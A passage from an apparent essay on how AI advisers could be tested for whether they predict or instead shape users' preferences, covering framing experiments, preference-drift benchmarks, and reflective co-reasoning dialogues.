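| Whichever plan the advice favours | 35% | 40% |
| Share satisfied just after the first choice | 90% | 90% |

Users are equally satisfied with both assistants. Of every 100 users, 65 chose consistently, and Assistant A guessed correctly for 55 of them, or 85 percent. Assistant B guessed correctly for half of them, which is no better than chance. Even 85 percent may not be impressive, because if 80 percent of consistent users want Bronze, an assistant could score 80 percent by guessing Bronze for everybody.

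If the assistant's guesses were clearly better than both the most popular answer and the human adviser's guesses, that would count in its favour. If they were no better, that would count against it, even if its users were grateful. If most users chose consistently but neither the assistant nor the adviser could predict their choices, Rizzo and Whitman would be right that the necessary knowledge is hard to get. If nearly everyone chose whichever option the framing favoured, Infante and colleagues' objection would hold for this decision, and better guessing wouldn't help.

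The coin toss is there because some users will stick with whatever they chose first. If the assistant always argued for its own guess first, it would seem to have predicted each of these users' judgements correctly. With the coin toss, researchers can check whether people who first heard the case for Gold are still more likely to want Gold three months later. If they are, the first conversation probably created part of the judgement that the assistant would otherwise get credit for predicting.

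Researchers can also compare advised users with those who saw only the plain table. Suppose many advised users make choices that differ greatly from both this group's choices and their own written statements. Some may have learned something, for instance that Bronze doesn't cover their asthma medicine, and researchers can verify that. If most of the others couldn't name any fact or consideration that had changed their minds, that would count against the assistant.

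Most existing accuracy studies test only whether the assistant guesses a user's preferences correctly, which is difficult when people change. *HorizonBench* (2026) uses long, artificially generated histories of users whose preferences change. In one of its tests, GPT-6 Astra picked the user's current preference 28.5 percent of the time and the outdated one 29.5 percent. A version of Gemini 4 did better, with 63.5 and 19.5 percent. Giving the models only a short extract that implied the change didn't improve either model's score, so the length of the history wasn't the main problem.

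When researchers ask people again, it would be better to get a fresh answer first, then show the old one and ask about any difference. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, then asked whether their preferences had stayed the same, and 92 percent agreed that they had. But people readily accept words they believe are their own, as the experiment with swapped responses found.

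To tell whether an assistant's effect on users is temporary or lasting, researchers would need to interview them at least twice afterward. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns, while *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that persisted. At the final interview, researchers could explain how the assistant had framed its advice, then use a price list like Allcott and Kessler's to find out what users would pay to keep that kind of help or to be rid of it.

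Some users may follow the frame only because they trust the assistant. Rizzo and Whitman made a similar point about defaults, which employees can sensibly read as recommendations. Goldin and Reck found some evidence against this at the company they studied, where employees who had not been automatically enrolled did not move their contributions to the new default rate. But a user has much better reason to treat an assistant's emphasis as advice than an employee has to treat a default that way. Researchers could tell some users that the emphasis was decided by a coin toss and see whether they still follow it.

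The dieter's case is harder because more than presentation changes between Monday and Thursday night. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes what they want. Hunger after a fourteen-hour shift may also change what the dieter wants, or it may be more like a default that she would rather ignore. No experiment can determine which it is. Researchers could ask her in advance, but she might answer differently on Thursday.

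The test also raises an ethical problem, because the coin will sometimes make the assistant favour the plan it thinks is worse for someone. The test therefore suits only decisions that people can reverse, and users would have to agree to it beforehand.

### When the user has no stable judgement

An assistant still has to do something for users whose choices depend on how the options are framed. Sunstein would look directly at their welfare, which helps when one option is much worse. In closer cases like Mary's, the result depends on somebody else's values, not the user's own judgement.

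Measuring how people feel is no easier. *Facing it* warns that people may misreport both their feelings and what they would pay, so the study used software that reads facial expressions. It found that calorie information affected people's emotions while they decided about a snack, but not while they watched film clips afterwards. Such a brief reaction is poor evidence about whether someone is better off.

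The assistant could instead abstain by listing the options in random order with the same facts about each. This takes none of the user's time and leaves every option open, as Sugden's opportunity criterion requires. It seems right when she is choosing between two dinners she would enjoy equally. But a random order lets chance decide for anyone who follows it, which is a poor way to choose a health plan if one option could leave her with a bill she can't pay.

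The alternative is to ask her, which respects her more than guessing or shuffling but takes time and attention. Ten questions a day at thirty seconds each would take about 30 hours a year, and someone who is tired of questions may say anything to end them. Reminders can be a burden too. Thunström cites work by Mette Damgaard and Christina Gravert in which the psychological burden of reminders to give to charity substantially affected whether people were better off for receiving them. An assistant can reduce the burden by asking once about a policy, such as whether she wants to hear about her diet when she orders late at night, but this works only if she has a view about it.

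The assistant could also help her work out what she thinks. In the Oxford philosophy paper *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines a personalised adviser with one model of who the user is and another of who she wants to be. If she rejects the second model, it may have been wrong about her, she may have changed, or she may be making excuses. The adviser then has to choose between holding her to her old values and adopting her new ones, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Lang's proposed solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons and can challenge each other's claims.

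Suppose the dieter says on Thursday night that she no longer cares about her diet. Lang's adviser would ask what had changed, and would need better reasons for a sudden reversal than for a small adjustment. If she explained that the diet was making her ill, it would revise its model of her. If the evidence was unclear, it would keep its current model until it learned more. She would get the pizza either way, because the adviser couldn't veto her decision.

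This seems a reasonable rule for what an assistant should remember, but it favours whichever judgement she recorded first, unless the adviser also asked her to justify the diet on Monday. Lang recognises that an adviser's false claims about a user may become true if she believes them. The paper suggests that advisers should have as little influence as possible unless the user chooses otherwise. Its argument is conceptual, and it doesn't test whether co-reasoning works.

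*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested something similar with 30 participants, using GPT-3.5, an old model. In one study, 21 people explained what counted as respectful behaviour by a character picking apples in a simple computer game. In the other, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare. The system showed participants examples, asked for their opinions, guessed which features they were relying on, and suggested others to consider. It then asked about a case where its prediction was uncertain. Afterwards, participants judged 50 new cases, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted a sample of the answers.

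| | With reflective dialogue | Without it | Average length of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 68% | 59% | 16 minutes |
| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 18 minutes |

The improvement is encouraging, but the system may not have learned what people already thought. Participants judged the 50 cases after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition of respect. The version without reflective dialogue therefore had to predict opinions that the dialogue may have changed. The second study also had only nine participants, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

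Talking wasn't always the most efficient method either. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgements, about seven minutes' work for the participant, predicted the rest with 79 percent accuracy. It helped that the network had a numerical description of each case, which everyday decisions rarely come with. In the apple study, where people disagreed more about what mattered, the same approach was only 59 percent accurate, and the dialogue did better.

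Sixteen minutes is far too long to spend choosing a pizza, but not choosing a health plan or deciding whether to have an operation. Even a neutral partner may also influence the answer. The models in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had instructions not to promote any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, yet people's priorities still shifted.

Researchers could test how much a reflective dialogue shapes the judgement it produces by randomising which features of a case the assistant suggests people consider. They would record people's verdicts before the dialogue and ask again a few weeks later. If the suggestions made no difference to the later verdicts, the dialogue probably helped people express something they already believed. If the verdicts followed the suggestions, and people couldn't say what they had learned, the dialogue would have influenced them much as the order of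 dishes on a counter influences what people choose to eat.
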